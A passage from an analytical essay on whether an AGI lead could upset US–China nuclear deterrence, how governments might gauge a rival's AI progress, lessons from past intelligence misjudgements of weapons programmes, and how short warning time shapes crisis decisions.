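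If retaliation remains possible, a superior economy or army is worth much less. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. A government whose survival is at stake will accept a very high risk. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a military advantage large enough to justify frantic racing or preventive strikes. He allows that AI capable of controlling people's minds would change this conclusion, but he considers such AI fanciful.

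He concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against nuclear forces that stay as they are, but he doubts this would tempt a leader into a premeditated attack. He thinks the greater risk would come in an intense crisis or early in a war, when each side already fears that the other is about to strike. If better targeting cut the loss from striking first from 60 to 45 in the earlier example of reciprocal fear, the state would attack once it put the chance of a rival attack above 45% instead of 60%, even though its strike would still fall far short of disarming the rival.

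Some countermeasures would add new dangers. Hidden bombs in a rival's cities would restore the threat of retaliation, but their discovery could start a crisis. Missiles that accept no instructions after launch are safe from hackers, but they could not be recalled if they were launched by mistake. Fearon's argument therefore does more to weaken the case for preventive war than to remove the risk of preemptive war.

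### Whether defenders could adapt in time

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to put in place. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, treats speed as the central issue. Nuclear deterrence survived earlier advances in weapons partly because they came gradually enough for rivals to adjust. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI could produce equally large and sudden advances.

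The essay still treats a disarming strike and missile defence as very difficult on their own, but considers a combination more plausible. Attackers could disrupt the enemy's command system for minutes or hours, use that time to hunt for launchers, and rely on missile defences to stop the few missiles the enemy still managed to launch. A state with a large lead could also avoid a direct attack and extract one concession at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This approach is risky because nobody knows in advance which demand the rival would go to war over.

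The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent this way. China has its own AI industry and could use it to improve its nuclear forces. As long as the improvements left Washington unsure that a strike would work, China would have time to make more of them. The essay considers Russia more vulnerable in the long run because Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI, and small nuclear powers more vulnerable still. The essay takes superintelligence much more seriously than most military analysis does, but its conclusion about the two leading AI powers is close to Fearon's.

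In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the more worrying argument that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic without wonder weapons. In a more technical version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he lists the main requirements as surveillance satellites, space-based missile defence and better weapons guidance. The technology for all of them is known, but it is too expensive or slow to deploy at the necessary scale. AI could change that in the mid-2030s by automating most of the engineering and cutting unit costs by orders of magnitude. In his view, only the United States and China could plausibly attempt it. Cheap hardware would weaken Fearon's objection that the task is too large, but the attacker would still have to use the complete system for the first time in a real war.

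Building that system would also take time. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile shield will take three years, an estimate the essay calls generous. A rival weeks from an intelligence explosion would therefore still need more than a few weeks to build a missile shield. Cyberattacks and persuasion could come much sooner because they need little new hardware. Governments can prepare for some of these threats before a crisis, for example by isolating their command systems. While the rival builds the systems that do need new hardware, a worried government can strengthen its nuclear forces instead of attacking.

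The size of a decisive lead also depends on how much damage the leading state is willing to accept. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes an advantage that guarantees victory from one that allows victory with almost no damage to the winner. An operation that disabled most of China's nuclear arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads. An American government that cared about its cities would probably not take that risk. A more ruthless government, or one that believed its own survival was at stake, might act with a smaller lead.

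### From capability to power

Even without nuclear weapons, a country with AGI would still have to turn it into something useful. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power from it. The AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects this will sometimes prove unworkable. The report identifies five ways AGI could affect the balance of power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the world's information, military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and political effects. Losing control of AI or suffering political upheaval could leave the first country to build AGI weaker than before.

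Fearon similarly argues that an AI system might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle disputes between agencies and train the forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well militaries absorb it.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI would also automate much of this work, including the factories. That could shorten the delay considerably, although he too expects years to pass before older militaries are hopelessly outclassed. The other side may catch up during that time. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for the leader to reshape the international order.

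A lead could still matter a great deal without threatening a rival's survival. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Losing a contest over Taiwan would be a serious setback for either side, but a preventive war that could turn nuclear is harder to justify when survival is not at stake.

### What leaders appear to believe

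Karl Mueller's warning that stability depends on leaders' beliefs applies even if Fearon is right about the weapons. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that strategic desperation led into a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the AI race decisively. He advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that governments have little influence here because AI companies attract investment by making large claims. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage.

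The evidence on American beliefs is mixed. A JPMorganChase report describes the American approach as a bet that frontier capability will bring "unassailable strategic advantage", and President Trump's slogan about winning AI is consistent with that description. But the senior national security figures interviewed by Pruet and colleagues were much less certain, and none was confident they could predict what AI would do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers.

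China seems to be making a different bet, which JPMorganChase describes as a wager on wide adoption of AI and on building it into physical systems. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would make little sense under that plan. Mueller adds that Beijing may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

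These are outside analysts' readings of policy and public debate, and Chinese leaders could change their minds. Delaney personally estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, partly because he thinks Chinese awareness of AI will grow in the coming years. A government could also misjudge what its rival believes. An American president who considers AGI decisive may assume that Chinese leaders agree, and prepare for an attack from a government that only intends to copy the technology.

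## What a government can learn about a rival's AI progress

A leader who believes that runaway AI could be decisive still has to find out how close her rival is to it. In the bargaining example, she had reason to attack once she put the probability of the shift above 37%. Her estimate depends on what her intelligence services can see, and much of the most important evidence is hidden.

### Visible and hidden signs

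Equipment is the easiest thing to observe. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) notes that frontier AI development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. New power supplies and big chip orders also involve outside suppliers, which gives spies more places to look.

But equipment shows only what a country might be able to do. From the outside, a data centre training a new model may look much like one running existing models for customers. Observers also tend to mistake resources for capability. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* gives China's electricity supply as an example. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

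Released models are better evidence because outsiders can test them. Most leading Chinese AI companies publish their model weights, so a foreign government can download a model and examine it on its own machines.

Algorithms are much harder to follow because a better training method or model architecture may need no new building. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it credited better algorithms, among other things, for the model's low cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

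Unreleased models are also hidden. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. The most direct sign of self-improvement, the share of research that AI does, is internal as well. Anthropic publishes its own figures by choice, but a secret government project would have no reason to. A spy might notice a company moving computing power from customers to research, but that shift also happens inside the company.

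### The gap between American and Chinese models

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American AI in months. They take a Chinese model's test scores, find the first American model to score as well, and count the time between the two release dates. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this with an index that combines many tests, and found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen. More recent estimates are similar; 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, gives six and a half months.

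The US government makes its own estimates at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which treats models like students sitting an exam. Its statistical method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fits all the scores together so that it can compare models across many tests. In May, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public.

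The lag also varies by skill. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, about six months earlier. In hacking, it matched one from February 2026, about four months earlier.

Other analysts compare scores directly, which can make the gap look tiny. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison from the autumn of 2026, in which the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A gap that small is consistent with a six-month lag, since the last few points on a test can take months to gain. A government adviser could honestly cite either that gap or the wider one on another index, where the leading Chinese model had 47 points and the leading American one 65 in late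 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Even public progress can surprise people. Before the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). Analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The alarm proved somewhat overdone. Government testers found that K3 was well below the newest frontier models at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one index, it fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026).

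All these comparisons cover only released models. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading its weights, which it could not do with a secret model. ChinaTalk's author adds about two months to the American lead because American companies wait longer to release models than Chinese companies do, but the two-month figure is a personal estimate.

Another method estimates a rival's progress from its computing power, and could in principle work even if the rival releases nothing. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the think tank IFP that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. However, an estimate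 based on computing power would miss an algorithmic breakthrough.

The gap suggests that Beijing has more reason than Washington to fear that its rival will reach an intelligence explosion first, though it doesn't show how far either country is from one. Beijing also has to guess at what the unreleased American models can do.

### Arnold's observability problem

Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's project if it came too close to superintelligence, so they would need to know how close it was. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that they could not reliably tell. He thinks MAIM relies too heavily on watching computing power, chips and data centres, when progress may depend as much on algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data.

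A government could therefore miss a breakthrough. Its spies might not notice that a rival had adopted a powerful new architecture, and the rival could have superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it. The government could also act on a false alarm. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and activate their sabotage plans, when China only wants to set up a national cloud computing service. Without better evidence, a government can't reduce both risks at once. If it acts on weaker signs, it will miss fewer breakthroughs but attack more harmless projects.

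Speed makes both errors harder to correct, because a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood it. There are also many laboratories to monitor, and Arnold counts at least a dozen working on frontier models in the United States alone, some spread over several sites. He expects monitoring to be easier for China, because security at American companies is poor, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that does far more domestic surveillance. A state that fears sabotage also has an incentive to spread false information to make its progress look slower, and a rival that knows this will find even true reassurances less convincing.

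Spying can also make the crisis worse. Arnold warns that there is little difference between watching a rival's research and stealing it, and that botched spy missions nearly caused dangerous escalation during the Cold War. He does not discuss sabotage, but a hacker who can read the records of a training run may also be able to corrupt the run. A company that finds the intruder can't easily tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage, so its government might mistake monitoring for preparation for an attack.

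Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the MAIM proposal, and Adam Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken attacks. But they argue that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects and governments that fear domination will consider sabotage in any case. They think MAIM would help because it includes talks about which activities are unacceptable, gradual steps of escalation, and verification measures such as chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They add that if a rival refused all of this while protecting its project against sabotage, other governments would learn something about its intentions.

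The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but it gives less reason to think governments would judge a rival's progress correctly. The most useful remedies need the rival's cooperation, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect states to adopt verification only under strong pressure. Until they do, a government following MAIM would have to depend on the unreliable signs Arnold describes. Refusing inspections is also ambiguous evidence, since a country might refuse to protect commercial or military secrets.

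### How much a warning should change a leader's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. To use invented numbers, suppose a leader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that her rival is on the verge of an intelligence explosion. Her analysts watch for an indicator, such as a sudden transfer of computing power to internal research. They believe it would appear in 80% of cases where the rival is that close and in 10% of cases where it isn't.

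In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be close in 50. The indicator would appear in 40 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 where the rival is not close. If the leader sees it, the probability that the rival is close rises sixfold, from 5% to about 30% (40 / 135), but the warning is still more likely to be false than true.

Suppose a second indicator also appears, equally accurate and independent of the first. On average, it would be present in 32 of the remaining 40 true cases and 9.5 of the 95 false ones, so the probability rises to 32 / 41.5, or about 77%, far above the 37% threshold.

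The second warning adds no information if it comes from the same source as the first. One defector might tell the same story to two allied intelligence services, which both report it to the leader. If the defector is wrong, both reports are wrong, so her estimate should stay at 30%. If she doesn't know the reports share a source, she will raise it to 77%.

The table covers only the cases where the second report repeats the first or is fully independent. In practice, she may just suspect that the reports share a source.

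| Chance that the second report repeats the first | Belief after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 75% | 34% |
| 100% | 30% |

She stays below the 37% threshold only if she thinks a common source is more than about 62% likely. Finding out where a report came from could therefore matter more to her decision than collecting another one.

The result also depends on how often the indicators give false alarms. If the rate were 30% instead of 10%, one warning would raise her belief to only 12%, and two independent ones to 27%. Nobody can measure the rate, because no intelligence explosion has happened. Her starting belief is also a judgement. At the 10% rate, a leader who began at 20% would reach 67% after a single warning, so two governments could look at the same evidence and make opposite decisions.

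Analysts can also mislead a leader by reporting only the warning signs that appear. If they track 20 independent indicators, each with a 10% false alarm rate, there is a 61% chance that at least two will appear even when the rival is not close to runaway self-improvement. If the rival were close, about 16 should appear. Seeing only two is therefore strong evidence that it is not close, but could sound alarming in a briefing that left out the 18 indicators that showed no warning.

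### Why there is no agreed threshold

The calculation assumes that everyone knows what counts as a true case, but researchers have not agreed on when an intelligence explosion starts. Chan and colleagues define it by how much progress has sped up, so observers could confirm one only after the acceleration had lasted for some time, when it might be too late to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose an earlier line, at "fully autonomous" AI research and development. They agree that a threshold such as "AGI" is too vague to deter anyone, but argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, while AI could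 take over research gradually and out of sight.

Full autonomy is also an imperfect sign of speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly. If people still do the rest, the project takes about five days, a twentyfold speedup. And a shortage of computing power could keep even a fully autonomous system from causing an intelligence explosion.

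CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI might be "neither discrete nor observable", and recommends that the United States track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. These measurements would help, but governments would still have to choose a threshold for concluding that an intelligence explosion had begun. The earlier the threshold, the more time they would have to respond, but the more projects it would include that would never lead to an explosion. Two governments could also choose different thresholds. If a company's staff still approved every major research decision, its government could sincerely deny that the research was fully autonomous, while a rival that looked only at the pace of progress might conclude that the explosion had begun.

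## How past estimates of secret weapons programmes went wrong

Intelligence agencies have often had to judge how close a foreign government was to a nuclear bomb or a large missile force, though never how close one was to an intelligence explosion. Declassified files and official inquiries now allow some of those judgements to be compared with the truth. The famous cases are mostly failures, partly because failures lead to inquiries, so they are useful for studying how errors happen but not for estimating how often agencies are wrong.

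### Programmes that were further along than analysts thought

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its forecast that the first Soviet bomb would be ready in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further analysis had made the forecast worse. In October 1946, the agency's analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953, but by December 1947 they doubted that a bomb could come before 1953.

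Western analysts estimated Soviet progress towards a bomb mainly from the supply of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the high-grade ore, Western governments restricted exports of equipment, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little ore of its own. Then, in early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for making uranium metal, and there was enough to make about 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts worked out that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but they rejected the idea because they believed Soviet ore reserves could not supply them. The calcium should have made them doubt their ore figures, which were wrong because the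 Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals.

The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. This is a form of mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will think and act as one's own side would. In June 1947, they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the analysts gave January 1950, 31 months later, as the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. But the Soviets knew a bomb was possible, and they had a published American account of the work, captured German scientists, and spies in the American project, though the CIA did not believe the spying had helped them.

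Even direct signs of progress did not change the forecast much. By July 1949, American analysts had evidence that the Soviets had completed what looked like a plutonium extraction plant. In an estimate published by the National Security Archive, the analysts suggested that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had any plutonium to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

Detection worked much better than forecasting. According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (2019), the CIA's director gave President Truman a report on 9 September 1949 of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible explanation. Yet Burr notes that three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts issued another paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet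 bomb. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb the following January. The CIA abolished the office responsible for the forecast later in 1950, after it had also failed to foresee the Korean War.

American agencies also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and missed some of its chemical weapons stores, according to the *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) by the WMD Commission, an official inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. After the war, inspectors found that Iraq had been enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, a 1940s method that other countries had long since given up.

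The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments suspected cheating but did not grasp the scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then privately pressed the Soviet Union to stop, and Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. As the WMD Commission points out, biological weapons are hard to find because much of the equipment has ordinary commercial uses and a small facility is easy to conceal.

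### Programmes that were smaller than analysts feared

Fear of a German bomb drove the American atomic project during the Second World War. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled to the United States expected their former colleagues to have a head start. But German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb programme, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when the Alsos intelligence mission found scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The American project continued anyway and produced a bomb after Germany had surrendered.

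The best-documented overestimate is the "missile gap". In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American analysts warned that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs as early as mid-1960. The U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), a joint estimate by the American intelligence agencies, gave lower figures. The table compares that estimate and the Air Force's dissent from it with the true numbers, from Parkinson and Potter's CIA history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011).

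| Date | Actual launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts knew a lot about Soviet missile tests and almost nothing about launch sites. They estimated the size of the force by calculating how many missiles Soviet leaders would need for various purposes, then judging which purpose those leaders had. Most agencies thought the aim was a substantial force for deterrence and preemptive attack. The Air Force thought it was decisive superiority, which is largely why its figure for 1963 was so much higher. The Soviets had instead chosen to build only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a better one. The first model flew well, but it needed huge support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

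The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959, he announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in papers that year. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax in 1961. He said Khrushchev cared more about appearing to have a great missile programme than about having one.

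Analysts also decided that their failure to find launch sites did not mean there were none, a step that the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) lists among the reasons for the overestimate. American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so they could have missed sites, but even a very incomplete search is evidence. At eight launchers per site, a layout that analysts assumed in 1961, a force of 160 would need 20 sites. If the planes had covered a tenth of the possible locations (an invented figure), they would have had a 90% chance of missing a single site but only about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing all 20. Finding nothing should therefore have raised the odds that there was one site rather than 20 about sevenfold.

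Politics made it harder to correct the numbers. When the agencies lowered their figures, senators questioned the CIA's director for hours about why the basis for the estimates had changed. The next estimate, in August 1960, had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual armed services. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Board of National Estimates, admitted in a draft briefing in early 1961 that the evidence on deployment was so poor that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave figures anyway because the threat was so important and defence planners needed them.

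Gathering better evidence was also dangerous. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, which ended the flights over the Soviet Union. Satellites began to replace them that August. Using satellite pictures, new data from missile tests and Penkovsky's documents, the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91. Analysts had earlier expected American bomber bases to be dangerously exposed in 1961, but the Soviet Union had only four launchers at the start of that summer.

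In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and held 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The WMD Commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgements before the war. They had collected very little good intelligence, so they relied on what they knew of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. He also continued to obstruct inspectors as if he had something to hide. Analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991 and were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

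These assumptions were reasonable at first. The Commission thought an estimate openly based on them would still have been wrong but much easier to defend. Instead, the analysts supported them with secret reports that were nearly worthless. The biological weapons assessment depended heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, and CIA officials failed to pass on serious new doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations.

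The Commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure, but found that the working environment discouraged scepticism. RAND classes the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003 as a preventive attack. The Commission's findings do not establish how far the intelligence caused the invasion, because it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

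### Missiles in Cuba and other discoveries

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 14 October, a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites there. The discovery allowed President Kennedy to impose a naval blockade and negotiate while the Soviets were still completing the sites.

Kent defended the forecast that Moscow would not put missiles in Cuba in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). The analysts had no direct evidence of the missiles, so they asked what Soviet leaders would consider sensible. They reasoned that Moscow had been cautious in earlier crises and must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent argued that Khrushchev, not the analysts, had misjudged the situation, since Americans reacted as strongly as the analysts had expected. A later CIA critique, *Revisiting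 Sherman Kent's Defense*, notes that the analysts had considered the correct hypothesis and dismissed it as contrary to past Soviet practice. Even a correct judgment of what would be wise for a rival is weak evidence of what the rival will do.

Kent also rejected the obvious remedy of assuming the worst, because leaders who hear constant alarms may stop listening or be frightened into a "drastically wrong" policy. In the bargaining model of preventive war, a worst-case estimate pushes a leader towards attack just as a true warning does.

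A true warning can also come from someone the government distrusts. Senator Kenneth Keating, a Republican critic of Kennedy, claimed on 31 August that there might be Soviet rocket installations in Cuba, but he later refused to give the CIA's director any details. According to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, many in Kennedy's cabinet were more inclined to dismiss the idea because Keating's claims were partisan.

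In 2007, Israel obtained photographs of a nearly finished nuclear reactor inside a building in the Syrian desert. American analysts were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant to extract the plutonium. President Bush declined to attack it, but Israel bombed it that September.

American agencies correctly assessed Libya's nuclear and chemical programmes after penetrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. They could follow the nuclear programme through its suppliers as well as inside Libya. The WMD Commission credits this intelligence work with helping Washington press Libya to dismantle both programmes.

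### Which errors carry over to AI

Western governments thought they had kept scarce uranium out of Soviet hands, but the Soviets had more ore than analysts believed and could use poor-quality ore. An analyst who judges a rival's AI by its supply of chips could make a similar mistake. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but China could have obtained more chips than Washington knows about, or its engineers could have found ways to do more with fewer, as DeepSeek's did with R1.

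The time the leader took is also a poor guide to how long a follower will take. Chinese companies can study published research and train their models on the outputs of better ones, and if an American company showed that AI could automate AI research, they would know it was possible. An estimate that they are seven months behind therefore does not mean that they will take seven months to catch up.

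Mirror-imaging can also exaggerate a threat, as it did when the Air Force assumed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority. American officials who think AGI will decide the contest with China may assume that Beijing is secretly racing to build it. Some analysts believe Chinese leaders mainly want to spread existing AI through their economy. If so, an estimate based on what China would need to win a race to AGI will be too high.

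Agencies may also overcorrect. After the intelligence failure of 1991, American analysts needed very little evidence to conclude that Iraq was hiding weapons. R1 and Kimi K3 both surprised American analysts, and after one or two more surprises an agency would find it difficult to report that it saw no sign of a Chinese breakthrough and believed there was none.

Misleading claims about AI progress are at least as likely as those about missiles were in the Cold War. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force for prestige, and AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate their progress. A government that fears sabotage has reason to understate its own. Both kinds of deception are easier with unreleased models because outsiders cannot test them. Companies may also gain contracts or lighter regulation if their own government thinks a rival is close to runaway self-improvement, much as the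 Air Force stood to gain if the Soviet missile force was thought to be large. Officials who know this could dismiss a company's warning even if it were true, as Keating's was.

Nuclear and missile programmes differ from AI research in the physical evidence they leave. An atomic test leaves radioactive debris, and analysts could recognise Soviet missile sites because they resembled the launch areas at the test ranges. A data centre may look no different from outside when the models inside begin to automate research. The Soviet biological programme is a closer match, because it used equipment that also had ordinary purposes and outsiders learned its size only after a defector revealed it. Governments tracking a rival's AI research may depend just as heavily on insiders, some of whom will be as unreliable as Curveball.

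Kent distinguished facts that somebody knows but an intelligence agency does not, such as the number of Soviet bombers, from matters that nobody knows, such as a decision a foreign government has yet to make. The size of the Soviet missile force was a secret that a satellite or a spy could uncover. A rival's current AI capabilities are also secrets, at least in part. But the rival's own researchers may not know whether their work will lead to an intelligence explosion. In that case, a spy with access to every file could learn only their best guess.

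American analysts also had time to correct their mistake about Soviet missiles. Nearly four years passed between the first large overestimate in December 1957 and the revision in September 1961, and the satellites that helped settle the question did not yet exist when it arose. Based on Chan and colleagues' averages, an intelligence explosion could be well under way in less than half that time.

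## How short decision time changes a crisis

A government that fears an intelligence explosion might have only weeks to act, and much of that time would pass before its leader knew there was a crisis. Spies would first have to notice a change in the rival's laboratories, and experts would have to work out what it meant. The leader would then have to weigh her options, consult any allies whose help she needed, and prepare a response.

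### A twelve-week budget

Suppose a rival makes an advance that will take it to a feared threshold, such as full automation of AI research, 12 weeks later. Detecting the advance takes five weeks and the technical assessment takes three, so the leader has four weeks left when the warning reaches her. The table gives invented figures for how many weeks each response would then take.

| Response | Deliberation | Allies | Preparation | Total |
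|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the armed forces have already planned | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Isolate the country's own command systems | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Negotiate a pause with allied support | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Plan a new attack with allies | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Only the first two responses fit into four weeks. But the 12-week figure is a forecast, and an error in it changes only the time left for deciding and responding, because detection and assessment take the same time regardless. If the threshold is actually a month closer, the rival crosses it just as the leader receives the assessment, and every response is too late. If it is a month further away, the leader has eight weeks and can choose any of the four responses.

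If her chance to attack is about to pass, she may also attack before she has the evidence she wants. In the earlier bargaining example, attacking was worth 6, while waiting was worth 2.6 if the threat was real and 8 if it wasn't. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real and she has to choose today, waiting is worth 5.3, which is less than 6, so she attacks.

Now suppose her agencies can produce another report in five weeks, which would confirm a real threat 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If she could still attack after reading it, waiting for the report would be worth about 6.6, more than attacking now. But the threshold is forecast to be only four weeks away. If the forecast is right, the report will come too late to be useful, and waiting for it is worth only 5.2. She should wait only if she thinks there is at least a 59% chance that the threshold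 is a month further away than forecast.

A government can gain time by preparing before a crisis. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments should write emergency plans in advance and activate them as evidence appears. Rich Girven of RAND reports that players in its AGI crisis exercises also saw a need to be able to act quickly. The kind of preparation matters. The planned attack is the fastest response in the table because the armed forces did most of the work beforehand. If diplomats had already drafted terms for a pause and agreed them with allies, they might negotiate one in three weeks instead of seven, although inspections could take longer to arrange.

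Leaders can also delegate authority in advance. President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. A leader worried about AI might let her cyber forces sabotage a rival's project as soon as certain signs appeared. This would save a week of deliberation, but someone might have used that week to notice that the signs had an innocent explanation.

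### Days in 1962 and minutes in a missile attack

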